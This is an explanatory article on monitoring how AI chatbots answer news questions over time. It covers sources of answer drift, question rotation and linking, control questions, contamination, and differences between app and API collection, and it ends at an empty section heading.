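# Tracking how AI chatbots answer questions about the news over time

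## How a chatbot produces a news answer, and why the answer changes

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer questions about current events, usually after searching the web. Their answers change over time because companies replace the models, searches return different pages, and the events themselves develop. Universities, fact-checkers, broadcasters and companies measure these changes by repeatedly asking chatbots questions over weeks or months. A chatbot is the whole product that a person uses, consisting of a language model and the instructions, filters and search tool that a company adds to it. A monitor is a programme that questions chatbots on a schedule and keeps the answers. A one-off audit tests a chatbot from outside at a single point in time.

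Most people do not get news from chatbots, but the share who do is growing. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey from August 2026 in which 15% of US adults got news this way at least sometimes, up from 9% in 2025. Another 20% did so rarely, and 65% never did. Only 1% preferred chatbots to other ways of getting news, although about half of US adults use chatbots for some purpose (Pew Research Center, *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots*, 2026). Worldwide, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (Reuters Institute, 2026) reports that 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Weekly use is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. Of all weekly users, 42% ask follow-up questions about a story and 35% ask for the latest news.

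*We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) cites a March 2026 poll in which 46% of Americans used AI to get news at least occasionally, whereas Pew's answers add up to 35% for any use at all. Wording may explain part of the gap, since Pew asked about chatbots, while "AI" can also include the generated summaries above search results. Intentions are a poor guide to use. In a February 2026 poll that Metaxa and Engler also cite, 39% of US voters said they were likely to consult a chatbot about candidates or elections. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of adults were doing this for that year's elections by October.

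### The path of one question

Suppose a ferry sinks at seven in the morning, and at ten someone asks a chatbot how many people died. Before the question reaches the model, the company's software adds standing instructions, called the system prompt, in front of it. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the prompt for Claude's website and apps gives the current date, which the model needs to interpret "this morning", and encourages certain habits of style. Anthropic, which makes Claude, updates the prompt periodically, but the updates do not apply to its API, the interface through which software sends questions to a model.

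Metaxa and Engler observe that companies are inconsistent about disclosing such changes. Anthropic publishes its current and past prompts with their dates. The programmer Willison (2026) compared successive versions in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*. Claude Haiku 4.5 received a new prompt in January 2026, three months after the first, under the same model name. The prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 added an instruction to keep answers concise and caveats brief, which could by itself remove "the toll may rise" from an answer about the ferry. When Willison asked the chatbot about a rule missing from the published text, it listed further blocks of instructions, including guidelines for web search and citation. A chatbot's description of its own instructions is not strong evidence, but if this one is right, Anthropic does not publish the parts most relevant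 to news.

A system prompt can itself contain news. Willison quotes one for Claude Opus 5 that includes a notice about export controls from after the model's training cutoff, along with an instruction to check for newer information where search is available.

Next, the chatbot either searches the web or answers without searching. Fable 5.1's training data end in June 2026, so without a search the model has no information about later events. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information, and users can also start a search themselves. The guide doesn't give a rule for when ChatGPT searches automatically. If OpenAI made searches less frequent, users would at most notice that answers came without links. Google decides by type of query. The Reuters Institute found that Google turns off AI Overviews, its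 generated summaries, for certain searches about breaking or developing news and shows links to original reporting instead.

A chatbot that does search may reword the user's question first. OpenAI says that when ChatGPT uses an outside search provider, it typically rewrites the question into one or more narrower queries, and may send others after reviewing the first results. It may also pass on a rough location inferred from the user's internet address, so the ferry question could bring up different pages in Manila and in Oslo. OpenAI describes this only in general terms. Because software writes the queries, changing the model can also change the queries and the pages they find.

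Several parties determine which pages a search returns. OpenAI's 2024 launch post, *Introducing ChatGPT search*, lists outside search providers and material supplied directly by partner publishers. Employees and students may get different results. OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu* states that their queries may go to Microsoft's Bing, and its *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes a configuration that reads OpenAI's stored copies of pages instead of the live web. In such a workspace, the answer about the ferry depends on whether OpenAI has stored a page since seven o'clock.

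Publishers also influence the answer, because they can refuse access to the programs that collect pages for AI companies. In February 2026, researchers at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI tested six chatbots on questions drawn from the same day's BBC reports. *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (Stanford HAI, 2026) reports that Grok 4 linked to the BBC in 28.5% of its responses, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. The researchers attribute these differences to the BBC's restrictions, and to how far each AI company complies with them, at least as much as to search quality. They infer this from the links, because outsiders cannot observe retrieval, the step in which a chatbot searches for and reads pages.

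The model then writes the answer piece by piece, drawing each piece at random from the likely continuations. The company decides which model writes it. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined what nine AI companies disclose about changes after release. All nine offer dated or otherwise versioned model names through their APIs. Five document a pinned version, a name that always refers to one exact model, and only two publish a list of the exact models behind their general names. DeepSeek, for instance, has used the name deepseek-chat for several successive versions since May 2024. None of the nine reveals in its API responses how it routes requests. In the consumer apps, a company can also switch models mid-conversation.

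Filters check the question before it reaches the model and the answer before it reaches the user. They can alter the instructions the model receives or block the exchange. A company can tighten a filter without changing the model or any version name. Abraham and Bucknall count an undisclosed change of this kind as a "silent update", just as they would an undisclosed new model. A user who gets a refusal about the ferry cannot tell whether it came from the model or a filter.

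A chatbot's stored memory of a user affects both its searches and the answers it writes. OpenAI introduced the feature in 2024, and most of its competitors followed. The memory can include a user's location, job and preferences, and material from earlier conversations. ChatGPT may draw on saved memories when it rewrites a question into a search query, so two people who type the same words may get answers based on different pages. The stored memory can change as a user chats, and the company also changes how the software uses it. Search Engine Land, in *ChatGPT releases Memory with Search*, reported that OpenAI had quietly added the use of memories in searches through a changelog entry.

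### Change and random variation

Researchers use "drift" to mean any change over time in the answers to the same questions, whatever its cause. Drift in news answers has three sources, which are the event, the retrieved pages, and the model and its settings. Suppose the chatbot reports four deaths at 10 a.m. and nine at 3 p.m. Rescuers may have found five more bodies. The toll may have been nine all along, and the afternoon search returned a better report. Or the company may have switched models at noon, and the new one used a paragraph that the old one had missed.

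These possibilities should be judged differently. When the event has moved on, the answer should change, and a chatbot that still answers "four" at three o'clock is wrong even though its answer is stable. Information about the event reaches the chatbot only through the pages it retrieves or, rarely, through a notice in its system prompt. An answer can therefore be hours out of date because the search keeps returning the morning's article, even if the model is not at fault.

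When a chatbot's answer is wrong, retrieval is the first cause to suspect. Stanford HAI's researchers sorted 1,497 wrong answers by cause, using three language models as graders. In 38.8% of cases the chatbot had failed to find relevant material, and in 32.7% it had answered from a related page with different facts. For example, when asked in Hindi what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, one model found an English-language industry site and answered 10%, but the figure in the BBC Hindi report was 7%. When a model did retrieve a correct source, it almost always extracted the right answer. The study classified errors rather than changes in answers over time, so it does not prove that retrieval causes most drift. But because chatbots depend so heavily on the pages they find, their answers will tend to change when those pages change.

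Answers also vary at random. Two identical requests sent in the same minute can get different answers because the chatbot chooses its words partly at random, and small differences in the search can add to the variation. The spread among answers when nothing is known to have changed is called the noise floor, and a difference between Monday's and Friday's answers means little unless it exceeds that spread. Metaxa and Engler therefore advise repeating each question fifteen to twenty-five times. Researchers can reduce the randomness by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, but only within one version of a model. Abraham and Bucknall point out that this does not guarantee the company will still be serving the same version next month.

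### Why a past answer is lost

If nobody asked a chatbot about a news event at ten o'clock, no one can later produce the answer it would have given then. A researcher would need the model, system prompt, filters and search index as they were at that time. Outsiders can get at most the model, and only while the company offers it. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) audited four models for bias in September 2025 and returned to them a year later. By then, companies had retired two of them and withdrawn a third from the access route the audit used. The fourth was still available under the same name, but its pattern of bias was significantly different.

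Old versions of news pages also go missing, because news sites rewrite developing stories at the same URL and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, has gaps. *News outlets like NYT and USA Today are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine* (Lozo, 2026) reports that major outlets now block the archive from saving their pages to keep their content out of AI training.

Answers that people did receive are also hard to find. Google's AI Overviews disappear when the user closes the page, as do ChatGPT's replies to people who have not signed in. OpenAI holds subscribers' conversations. The Internet Archive has begun to save some answers. *Ask Me Twice (Memory in the age of ephemeral AI)* (Graham, 2026) describes a project that puts questions to many chatbots on a schedule and stores the replies in the Wayback Machine. The archive's staff write hundreds of questions a day based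 on the news, according to a CNN profile relayed in Slashdot's *The Internet Archive now captures AI-generated content, including Google's AI Overviews*.

### Monitor or one-off audit

Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Alex Engler, who directs a centre on media and democracy there, argued in August 2026 that researchers should question chatbots daily or weekly on a wide range of topics, much as economists follow a panel of households for years. Their reason is that language models are dynamic, ephemeral, embedded and personalized. *Dynamic* covers both random variation and real change, including changes that companies do not announce. *Ephemeral* means that answers disappear and nobody can go back and question last month's chatbot. *Embedded* means that a model works inside a larger system of filters, tools and hardware, so the same model may perform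 differently in two products, and a small model on a phone may perform differently from a large one in a data centre. *Personalized* refers to memory and settings. Metaxa and Engler do not expect companies to supply the records, because social media firms restricted researchers' access to data. They have a stake in the argument because they run a monitor of this kind, AI Watchman.

The four properties do not support the conclusion equally. Ephemerality supports it best, because nobody can go back and collect the answer to a question that was never asked. Change also supports it, once repeated queries have separated it from random variation. Embedding is a reason to test the product that people use, but a one-off audit can do that just as well. Personalization partly weakens the conclusion, because a monitor that uses a fresh account every week builds a long record of answers that a user with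 two years of stored memories may never see.

Monitoring is also expensive, as Metaxa and Engler concede, because it means repeating many questions across chatbots, languages and devices for as long as the monitor runs. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), the paper on AI Watchman, reports that audits at a single point in time are still the most common kind, even though researchers have long acknowledged the value of repeating them.

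For many questions one good audit is enough. It can establish that a fault exists, compare several chatbots over the same days, or trace errors to their causes, as the Stanford researchers did in 14 days with 12,600 responses. It can also show the direction of a strong tendency that many models share. Facchini had models decide how much to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university. Founders from elite universities received more in all 16 model runs, spread over 13 months, but in the one model still available under its 2025 name, the effect had shrunk to about four fifths of its earlier size. Those models judged fixed texts without searching. Accuracy on news also depends on the pages a chatbot finds, so a figure for it probably goes out of date faster.

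A monitor is needed to answer questions about a particular time, such as whether a chatbot is more accurate than it was in spring, in which week it began to refuse a topic, or what it was telling voters just before an election. Facchini proposes a cheaper alternative, a new audit each time a company changes its model. This requires companies to announce their changes. Facchini found that they promise between zero and six months' notice, in documents they can edit at will, and that they failed to give the promised notice in both cases that could be checked. These audits could also miss changes in news answers that happen while the model stays the same, for example when a publisher blocks a crawler or a search engine reorders its results.

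## Choosing the questions

A monitor can repeat the same questions word for word in every round or write new ones each time from the latest news. Fixed questions make the rounds comparable. If a chatbot answers 90 of 100 correctly in March and 84 in April, a change in the questions cannot be the cause. Over time, though, people lose interest in the subject, and newer models learn the answers in training, so a right answer no longer shows that the chatbot can find news. Fresh questions stay close to what people are asking now, but the score may fall because April's questions are harder than March's.

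One compromise is to keep the wording fixed and update the answers. *OKBench* (2025) describes FreshQA as a set of around 600 questions written by people, who also revise the answers as the world changes. The questions have still gone stale, since models can answer many of them without looking anything up. When Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025), in *LIVENEWSBENCH*, tested models without internet access, Gemini 3 Pro answered 74.3% of the questions correctly, including 46.8% of those classed as fast-changing. A single event can also make a fixed set of questions outdated. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, had to add Kamala Harris to their questions when Joe Biden withdrew, and kept asking about Biden to keep the series intact.

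*RealTime QA* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2022) was an early experiment with fresh questions. Every Saturday from June 2022, the researchers took about 30 multiple-choice questions from the weekly news quizzes of CNN, The Week and USA Today and posted them online. Anyone could enter a system until the next set appeared. Over the first year's 1,470 questions, GPT-3 chose the right option 66.5% of the time with Google search and 44.9% without it. The researchers, using Google themselves, scored 96.7% on a sample of 300. About 12% of the questions needed no recent news. For instance, in the week Microsoft retired Internet Explorer, one quiz asked what year the browser first appeared.

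The question format affected scores as much as the news did. When "none of the above" replaced a random option, GPT-3's score with search fell from 66.5% to 58.4%. When GPT-3 had to write the answer without any options, it matched the answer key exactly only 34.6% of the time. Changing the answer format partway through monitoring can therefore cause a large drop in scores by itself.

*NeoQA* (2025) ran into the problem of unequal rounds when it used 2,208 questions from these quizzes, dated June 2022 to September 2024. All the models did consistently worse on the later questions, which suggests that their training data contained less and less about the events. But the paper concedes that the later questions may have differed in other ways, and nothing linked one week's quiz to the next.

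### Replacing part of the set

School testing has a remedy for this. TIMSS, an international study of mathematics and science, tests pupils every four years and has tracked trends since 1995. Aldrich, Bookbinder and Khorramdel (2024), in *Developing the TIMSS Mathematics and Science Achievement Instruments*, give its guiding rule: "If you want to measure change, do not change the measure." But textbooks and curricula do change, so TIMSS retires some questions after each round and writes new ones. According to TIMSS, about two-thirds carry over each time, and a question typically appears in three rounds. The US Current Population Survey, a household survey, rotates households instead of questions. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, each group of households takes part for four months, drops out for eight and returns for four more, so 75% of the sample is the same from one month to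 the next.

Suppose a monitor asks 100 questions in March. For April, it replaces 50 of them with new ones, and the overall score falls from 90% to 84%.

| Questions | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Kept in both rounds (50) | 45 right (90%) | 45 right (90%) |
| Retired after March (50) | 45 right (90%) | not asked |
| New in April (50) | not asked | 39 right (78%) |
| All (100) | 90% | 84% |

The chatbot did as well in April as in March on the questions kept from March. Its overall score fell only because the new questions were harder, and after adjusting for that difference, its April score is still 90%. If it had instead answered 42 of the kept questions and 42 of the new ones correctly, its overall score would still have been 84%, but the lower score on the kept questions would point to a real decline.

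Harder questions don't lower every chatbot's score by the same amount, so it would be wrong to add the same number of points to every April score. Test designers often use the Rasch model, which *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) applies to language models. In this model, ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − β, where θ is a chatbot's ability, β is a question's difficulty and P is the probability of a right answer. A drop from 90% on the old questions to 78% on the new ones is a drop from 2.20 to 1.27 on this scale, so the new questions are harder by 0.93. A weaker chatbot that gets 60% on the old questions should get about 37% on the new ones, a loss of 23 points compared with 12 for the better chatbot.

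The overlap also has to be large enough to distinguish real changes from chance. With 50 kept questions, each one is worth two percentage points. If ten answers flip between rounds by chance, the standard error of the change is about six points, so the overlap in the table cannot rule out a real fall of that size. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) describes the same problem in linking old and new AI benchmarks through the six or seven models tested on both. Overlaps that small could reliably detect a stretching of the scale only when it was near 25%. Detecting a 10% stretch would take roughly 23 to 31 models.

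The difficulty of a news question changes as the question ages, a problem that school tests mostly avoid. Kasai and colleagues found that GPT-3 with Google search held steady or improved for about 24 hours after they posted a set of questions, then became much worse as the search returned less suitable articles. A question can also become easier once anniversary articles appear or a new model has the event in its training data. A monitor should therefore carry over only questions with settled answers, such as which port the ferry had left, and keep some of them for several rounds to see how their difficulty changes.

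Researchers can also link rounds by having the same models answer the questions in every round. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains that these models' results put all the sets of questions on one scale. For a news monitor, researchers could keep their own copy of a model and have it answer each question from the saved articles behind it. If the model's score drops, the new questions are harder to answer from the articles. This method would not detect whether the articles had become harder to find.

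The same question can give a false result if the circumstances change. In 1986 the reading scores of US 9- and 17-year-olds dropped sharply in the National Assessment of Educational Progress, the country's main school survey. In *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988) ruled out errors in sampling and scaling, but not changes in how the test was run. Education Week (1988) reported that the assessment's staff then gave both the 1984 and the 1986 tests to one sample of students. The drop probably came from asking old questions in a new context, Rothman (1990) reported in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*. For a chatbot, the context includes any earlier questions in the conversation and any instructions given with the question. A monitor should open a new conversation for each question and keep the instructions the same.

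### Control questions

Researchers can use overlapping questions to see that answers have changed, but if the questions are about current events, the cause could be a change in the chatbot or in the world. Control questions have right answers that do not depend on current events. If a chatbot starts getting these wrong too, the news alone does not explain the change.

Questions can be sorted by how quickly their answers change, as in *CRAG* (2024), a test of question answering with web search. Its categories are answers that change within seconds (a share price), no more than daily (tonight's basketball game), no more than yearly (last year's Grammy winners), and never (a date of birth). Only questions whose answers never change can serve as controls. Some of these should be obscure enough that the chatbot has to look them up, because a question it can answer from memory will not reveal a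 change in its search tool.

The most informative controls match the news questions in subject, kind of answer and need to search, and differ only in the period they ask about. For example, the event-independent version of "How many people have died in ferry accidents in the Philippines this year?" is "How many people died in ferry accidents in the Philippines in 2015?" Questions without a single right answer can also be paired. "What is the debate about ferry safety in the Philippines?" becomes "What was the debate about ferry safety in the Philippines before 2020?" Cen and colleagues did this when they asked about election issues "prior to 2024".

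If only the answer about this year changes, the likely cause is a new accident or new reporting. If the answer about 2015 changes too, the cause is more likely the model, its settings or its search tool. This inference can fail because newspapers publish histories of earlier disasters after a new one, which changes the pages about 2015 as well. A company may also tighten its filters on a sensitive subject, which would affect both answers. It therefore helps to include questions on unrelated subjects, as Cen and colleagues did with mathematics, medicine and general knowledge. If the answer to the 2015 ferry question changes but the answers to arithmetic questions do not, a filter or search change is a better guess than a new model.

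Such controls are cheap enough to run every day. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) ran about 100 fixed tasks with definite answers on the leading models daily, for less than $50 a run. In the second half of August 2026, accuracy varied enough from day to day that the top three models frequently swapped places. An earlier nine-day trial in July suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol had become worse within days, and on 29 July OpenAI announced changes to the model. Given the ordinary variation, nine days of scores would be weak evidence on their own, but together with the announcement they suggest that a small control set can detect a change before the company reports it.

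### Wording

Suppose a ferry sinks and a false rumour spreads that the crew abandoned the passengers. A monitor can test a chatbot on this claim in three ways. It can ask a neutral question, such as "What did the crew do when the ferry sank?" It can ask a false-premise question, which assumes the rumour is true, such as "Why did the crew abandon the passengers?" Or it can try to manipulate the chatbot into spreading the rumour, with a request like "Write a news report about how the crew abandoned the passengers."

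Results from the neutral wording are closest to what ordinary users receive, provided they ask in roughly that way. The false-premise wording shows how chatbots answer people who already believe the rumour. The manipulative wording measures how readily a chatbot will help a propagandist. It doesn't directly measure what chatbots tell ordinary readers, who would see the resulting article elsewhere.

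NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, uses all three wordings (neutral, false-premise and manipulative). Its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* answers critics who call the loaded prompts misleading by pointing out that some people do come to chatbots with assumptions or agendas. This justifies asking such questions, but an average over the three wordings can be far from the rate across real users. If a chatbot repeats a rumour in 5% of neutral tests, 20% of false-premise tests and 50% of manipulative tests, the average is 25% when there are equal numbers of each. But if 90% of users ask neutrally, 9% assume the rumour is true and 1% want propaganda, the rate across users is 6.8%. Nobody outside the chatbot companies knows the real proportions, so a monitor should report each wording separately and keep the mix constant from round to round.

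### Making fresh questions automatically

RealTime QA depended on quiz writers at three news sites for its questions. Zhang and colleagues used language models to write the questions for LiveNewsBench, so they can produce a new set every quarter. The first release cost about $700.

The process starts from Wikipedia's archive of current events, which summarises major news day by day. GPT-4.1 turns each summary into a search query. The search covers about 100 approved news outlets and the period from 3 days before the event to 11 days after. The software adds the articles that Wikipedia cites and downloads archived copies of all the articles. GPT-4.1 then discards those about other events, which leaves an average of 5.3 articles per event.

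GPT-5.1 then reads the articles, drafts several questions and selects the best, or skips the event if none is good enough. If there are several articles, the question must require information from more than one of them. It must make sense to someone who has not seen the articles, and its answer must be a short fact that is unlikely to change. One question the researchers give as a good example, about Argentina's $Libra cryptocurrency, is how long after a company's supportive post the president's office issued a statement blaming that company. The answer is 10 hours and 2 minutes.

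Each question goes through two automatic checks. First, GPT-5.1 answers it again from the articles, and the software drops the question if the new answer disagrees with the original. The model then checks the question against a reworded version of the rules. One of the researchers accepts or rejects the remaining questions, without editing them, until 200 are accepted. The researcher rejected about 15% of the questions at this stage. An outside researcher reviewed 100 of these decisions and agreed with 92%.

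A model that checks questions it wrote may let its own misreadings through. The researchers still used one model for both steps because other models often failed to derive the right answers and would have eliminated the hard questions. This seems to have done little damage, since the six models tested ranked in the same order on all 340 questions as on the 200 that people had checked, and their scores differed by no more than about five points.

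The test uses only events from the most recent two months so that the questions fall outside the models' training data. For the first release, those months were November and December 2025. Older questions go into a set for training search tools. The researchers also checked for memorised answers by switching off internet access. Scores fell to between 3.5% and 21.5%, and some of the correct answers they examined were good guesses. Several models, for example, inferred from history that the CIA was the US agency that had struck a dock in Venezuela. This safeguard stops working once models are trained on later data. Claude Fable 5.1's training data run to June 2026 and may well cover everything in the first release.

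With search, scores ranged from 11% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to 90% for GPT-5.2 with OpenAI's search tool. In the researchers' search software, which allowed five searches and five page visits, DeepSeek V3.2 did best with 84.5%. Scores depended heavily on the software used with the model. GPT-5.2 scored 74% in the researchers' software, 16 points below its result with OpenAI's tool, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% in the researchers' software and only 40% with Anthropic's tool. When the researchers limited GPT-5.2 to one search, its score fell to 62.5%. A company that reduced searches to save money could therefore make its chatbot less accurate without changing the model.

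These figures don't measure how often chatbots get ordinary news questions wrong. According to the instructions, questions should be very challenging and impossible to answer with a single Google search, and few people would ask about the 10 hours and 2 minutes. The test also excludes facts that may change as a story develops, such as the number of victims, which is the most obvious thing to ask about a sunken ferry. Zhang and colleagues are working on a separate version for questions whose answers change.

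For tracking change over time, the greater weakness is that successive releases share no test questions. Costa argues that refreshed benchmarks still need explicit links between releases before anyone can read a trend from them. If the best score were 90% in one quarter and 84% in the next, readers could not tell from the published scores alone whether the searching had become worse or the questions harder. Running the same pinned versions on both releases would help, as would carrying over 50 unpublished questions.

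### Languages and local news

LiveNewsBench draws on English-language reporting of events important enough to appear in Wikipedia's world summary. Its approved outlets include the English editions of *Le Monde* and *Der Spiegel*, several Indian newspapers, and the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik, which the researchers include to provide diverse perspectives. The list has no Hindi or Spanish outlets and very few that would cover a town council. RealTime QA used a narrower set of sources, taking its quizzes from two American sites and one British one.

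A monitor that adds languages can translate one set of questions into all of them. This makes the results comparable, but the Hindi questions may then cover stories that mattered mainly to English speakers. Writing questions from reports in each language is closer to what people ask, but the Hindi questions may be harder than the Spanish ones, just as April's may be harder than March's. The remedy is also similar. The monitor can use a common core of translated questions about international events and add a separate set from local reports for each language. The core allows comparison between languages, and the local sets show how well a chatbot serves each group of readers. The language of the source matters because a model can get a question wrong by relying on a page in another language, as one did when it used an English page to answer Stanford's Hindi question about Indian sailors.

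Translation can change a question's difficulty. TIMSS asks its questions about money in an invented currency, the zed, so that no country's pupils have to work with awkward converted sums. It also has each translation verified and asks countries to look for odd results that a bad translation might have caused, as Aldrich and colleagues describe. News questions cannot use invented units, but they can avoid answers that depend on conversion, such as the cost of a ferry in dollars when local reports give it in pesos. A speaker of the language should also check that the names and places are the ones local people use.

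Answers about local news are harder to monitor because few pages report each story. A national disaster may have hundreds of articles, while a school closure may have only one, in a local newspaper. If that newspaper blocks the chatbot's crawler, the chatbot can suddenly lose access to the right answer. Scores on local questions will therefore fluctuate more, and a monitor needs questions from many places so that one newspaper's decision does not look like a change in the chatbot.

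### Why some questions stay unpublished

Companies can fix the specific failures people report to them. In January 2026 the Guardian reported that Google's AI Overviews gave misleading information about liver tests. The summaries then disappeared for the searches the newspaper had quoted, such as "what is the normal range for liver blood tests". According to Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation*, the Guardian found that a reworded search, "lft reference range", could still produce a summary. Independent checks several hours after the Guardian's report found no summaries for any of the variants tested. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google Pulls AI Health Summaries After Concerns over Misleading Information* reports that Google told the newspaper it did not comment on individual removals.

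The case concerned health, but a news monitor that published its questions would face the same problem. A monitor that repeated only the quoted search would have recorded a complete repair, even though people who typed the shorter version could still get the bad summary. Google may have made a wider repair soon after, and it has a reason to look beyond the exact words. In *AI Overviews*, an account of earlier embarrassments, Google wrote that odd answers, such as one about how many rocks a person should eat, had helped it find general weaknesses in handling nonsensical and satirical material. Publicity can therefore improve a chatbot for everyone, but the published question is no longer a reliable measure of that improvement.

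Published questions can also reach a chatbot without anyone trying to fix its answers. If they enter the training data, the model may learn the answers. *JudgeAgent* (2025) simulated this by training models on test questions. Their scores rose notably on those questions, with a marked gap between that gain and the gain on follow-up questions. A chatbot with search can also find a test's answer key on the web while taking the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that this was possible for nearly a quarter of the questions in one older medical test. A news monitor is especially exposed, because its report on a false rumour may be one of the few pages about that rumour. The chatbot could then improve by reading the monitor's findings.

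TIMSS keeps its repeated questions secret and has reviewers sign confidentiality agreements. NewsGuard gives its prompts to researchers on request. Secrecy prevents outsiders from judging the questions. A monitor can reduce this problem by publishing questions when it retires them and keeping only the overlapping ones private.

A monitor cannot keep its questions completely secret, because the chatbot's company receives every one it asks. A fixed set sent every morning from the same account would be easy to recognise. To check whether the company is fixing individual questions rather than the underlying fault, the monitor can write two versions of a question with the same answer and publish only one. If the chatbot improves only on the published version, the company has probably fixed just that question.

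## Collecting and storing the answers

The people running a monitor must decide how to ask its questions. They choose whether to use the consumer app or the API, which model name to request, whether to turn on search and whether to log in. They also choose where, in which language, at what hour and how often to ask. All of these choices affect the answers, so changing one partway through can make it look as if the chatbot has changed.

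### App or API

Software can send thousands of questions through an API, request a model by name and get the answers back as structured data. But most people use the app, which adds a system prompt, filters and memory that the API leaves out. To collect answers from the app, people must type in the questions or software must operate a web browser. Both methods are slow, and the software tends to fail when a company redesigns its page.

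In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) put identical questions from nine standard tests to seven models between March and May 2026, through both the apps and the APIs of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their software waited until every session was ready, then submitted each question to all of them within seconds, so an update was unlikely to fall between two answers. The API answers were on average 3.4 percentage points more accurate. The gap ranged from 1.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash Thinking to 4.6 for GPT-5.4 Thinking, which is about the difference between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 when both run through the API. The models also ranked differently, with an average correlation of 0.52 between the app and API rankings (1 would mean the same order).

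The researchers then tried to make the API behave like the app. When they added publicly circulated copies of the companies' system prompts, the API's repeated answers became about as inconsistent as the app's. Accuracy barely changed, and the average absolute gap between the app and the API went from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the temperature made no significant difference either. Companies do not reveal whether the app and the API run exactly the same model, so some of the gap may come from different models.

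These tests ran without web search, but for news the bigger difference is in the sources. *ChatGPT as a news recommender system* (2025) compared the sources ChatGPT cited for news questions in German-speaking countries. According to the technology site The Decoder, the researchers, from the University of Hamburg and the Leibniz Institute for Media Research, collected more than 24,000 answers over five weeks. Two news sites owned by Axel Springer, a publisher that licenses its content to OpenAI, supplied about 13% of the references in the web version and 2% through the API. Public broadcasters supplied 34.6% and 12.2%, respectively. Encyclopedic sources such as Wikipedia made up almost 15% of the API's references. A monitor that used only the API would have badly underestimated how often ChatGPT sent German readers to Axel Springer's sites.

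Some of this divergence is random. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) found that ChatGPT's app and API shared only about 4% of their cited pages for the same question. That figure is hard to interpret unless we know how much two answers from the same app overlap. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 each of 50 health questions three times through each route. Two answers from the same route shared 17–18% of their cited pages, while two from different routes shared 10.9%. So even a chatbot that has not changed will mostly cite different pages the next time, and switching routes adds to the difference. The medical content varied much less than the sources.

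The gap between the app and the API varies, so researchers can't measure it once and subtract it from every API result. Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 asked users for more information more often in the app than through the API (76% of answers against 54%), while GPT-5.4 did so less often (52% against 77%). In one of Encarnación and colleagues' tests, the app was 2.6 points less accurate than the API without search and 3.8 points more accurate with it. The gap persists in newer models. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026), which gave personality questionnaires to models including GPT-6 Luna, found that answers through the API were less hostile.

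A monitor that reports what chatbots tell the public should collect answers from the app. If that is too expensive for every question, it can run the full set through the API and ask the app a sample of the questions in the same minute. If the app's answers change but the API's do not, the company has probably changed something that API users do not get, such as the system prompt, and a monitor that used only the API would miss the change.

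### Model name, search and account

An API user can often request a pinned version of a model, so that any drift in the answers must come from the pages, the events or the software around the model. But the public may have moved on to another model. A user who requests a general model name gets the company's replacements as they are released, but can't explain the resulting jumps in the answers from the name alone. A poor choice is fairly easy to recognise afterwards. A pinned series may stay flat while users report changes, then end abruptly when the company retires the model. Under a general name, the answers to control questions and news questions may all shift on the same day.

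Apps usually offer only general model names, so researchers have to rely partly on dates to identify the version. Pu and colleagues collected their main data in April 2026, after an update to GPT-5.3 Instant on 16 March and before the release of GPT-5.5 on 23 April. When they tested ChatGPT's new health feature in August, GPT-5.4 was no longer available in the app.

Search should normally be on for news questions, although it makes the answers more variable. When Encarnación and colleagues enabled search in the app for a test of social bias, the share of questions with inconsistent answers over three attempts rose from 14.7% to 21.2%. Asking a small set of questions with search off is still useful for separating the model's effect on the answers from that of its sources. Not every app allows turning search off, and Wang and colleagues had to ask Gemini in the prompt not to search.

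A chatbot may not search even when search is turned on. In *Sources of Truth*, Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026) put mental health questions to three free products in their default settings. ChatGPT gave no source in 14.5% of its answers, Google's AI Overviews in 7.1% and Perplexity, an AI search engine, in 0.3%. If the share of answers without links suddenly rises, or the answers mention nothing that happened after the model's training cutoff, the chatbot has probably stopped searching for some questions.

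A logged-out session is the cleanest baseline because it has no stored memories, but it excludes subscriber-only models and the personalization that regular users get. To test paid models, Wang and colleagues used three to five new accounts for each company, turned off memory and chat history, and asked each question in a fresh chat. With memory left on, an account would gradually fill with the monitor's own questions, and that alone could make its answers drift. Researchers can check for this by opening a new account every month and asking it the same questions as the old one.

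### Location, language and timing

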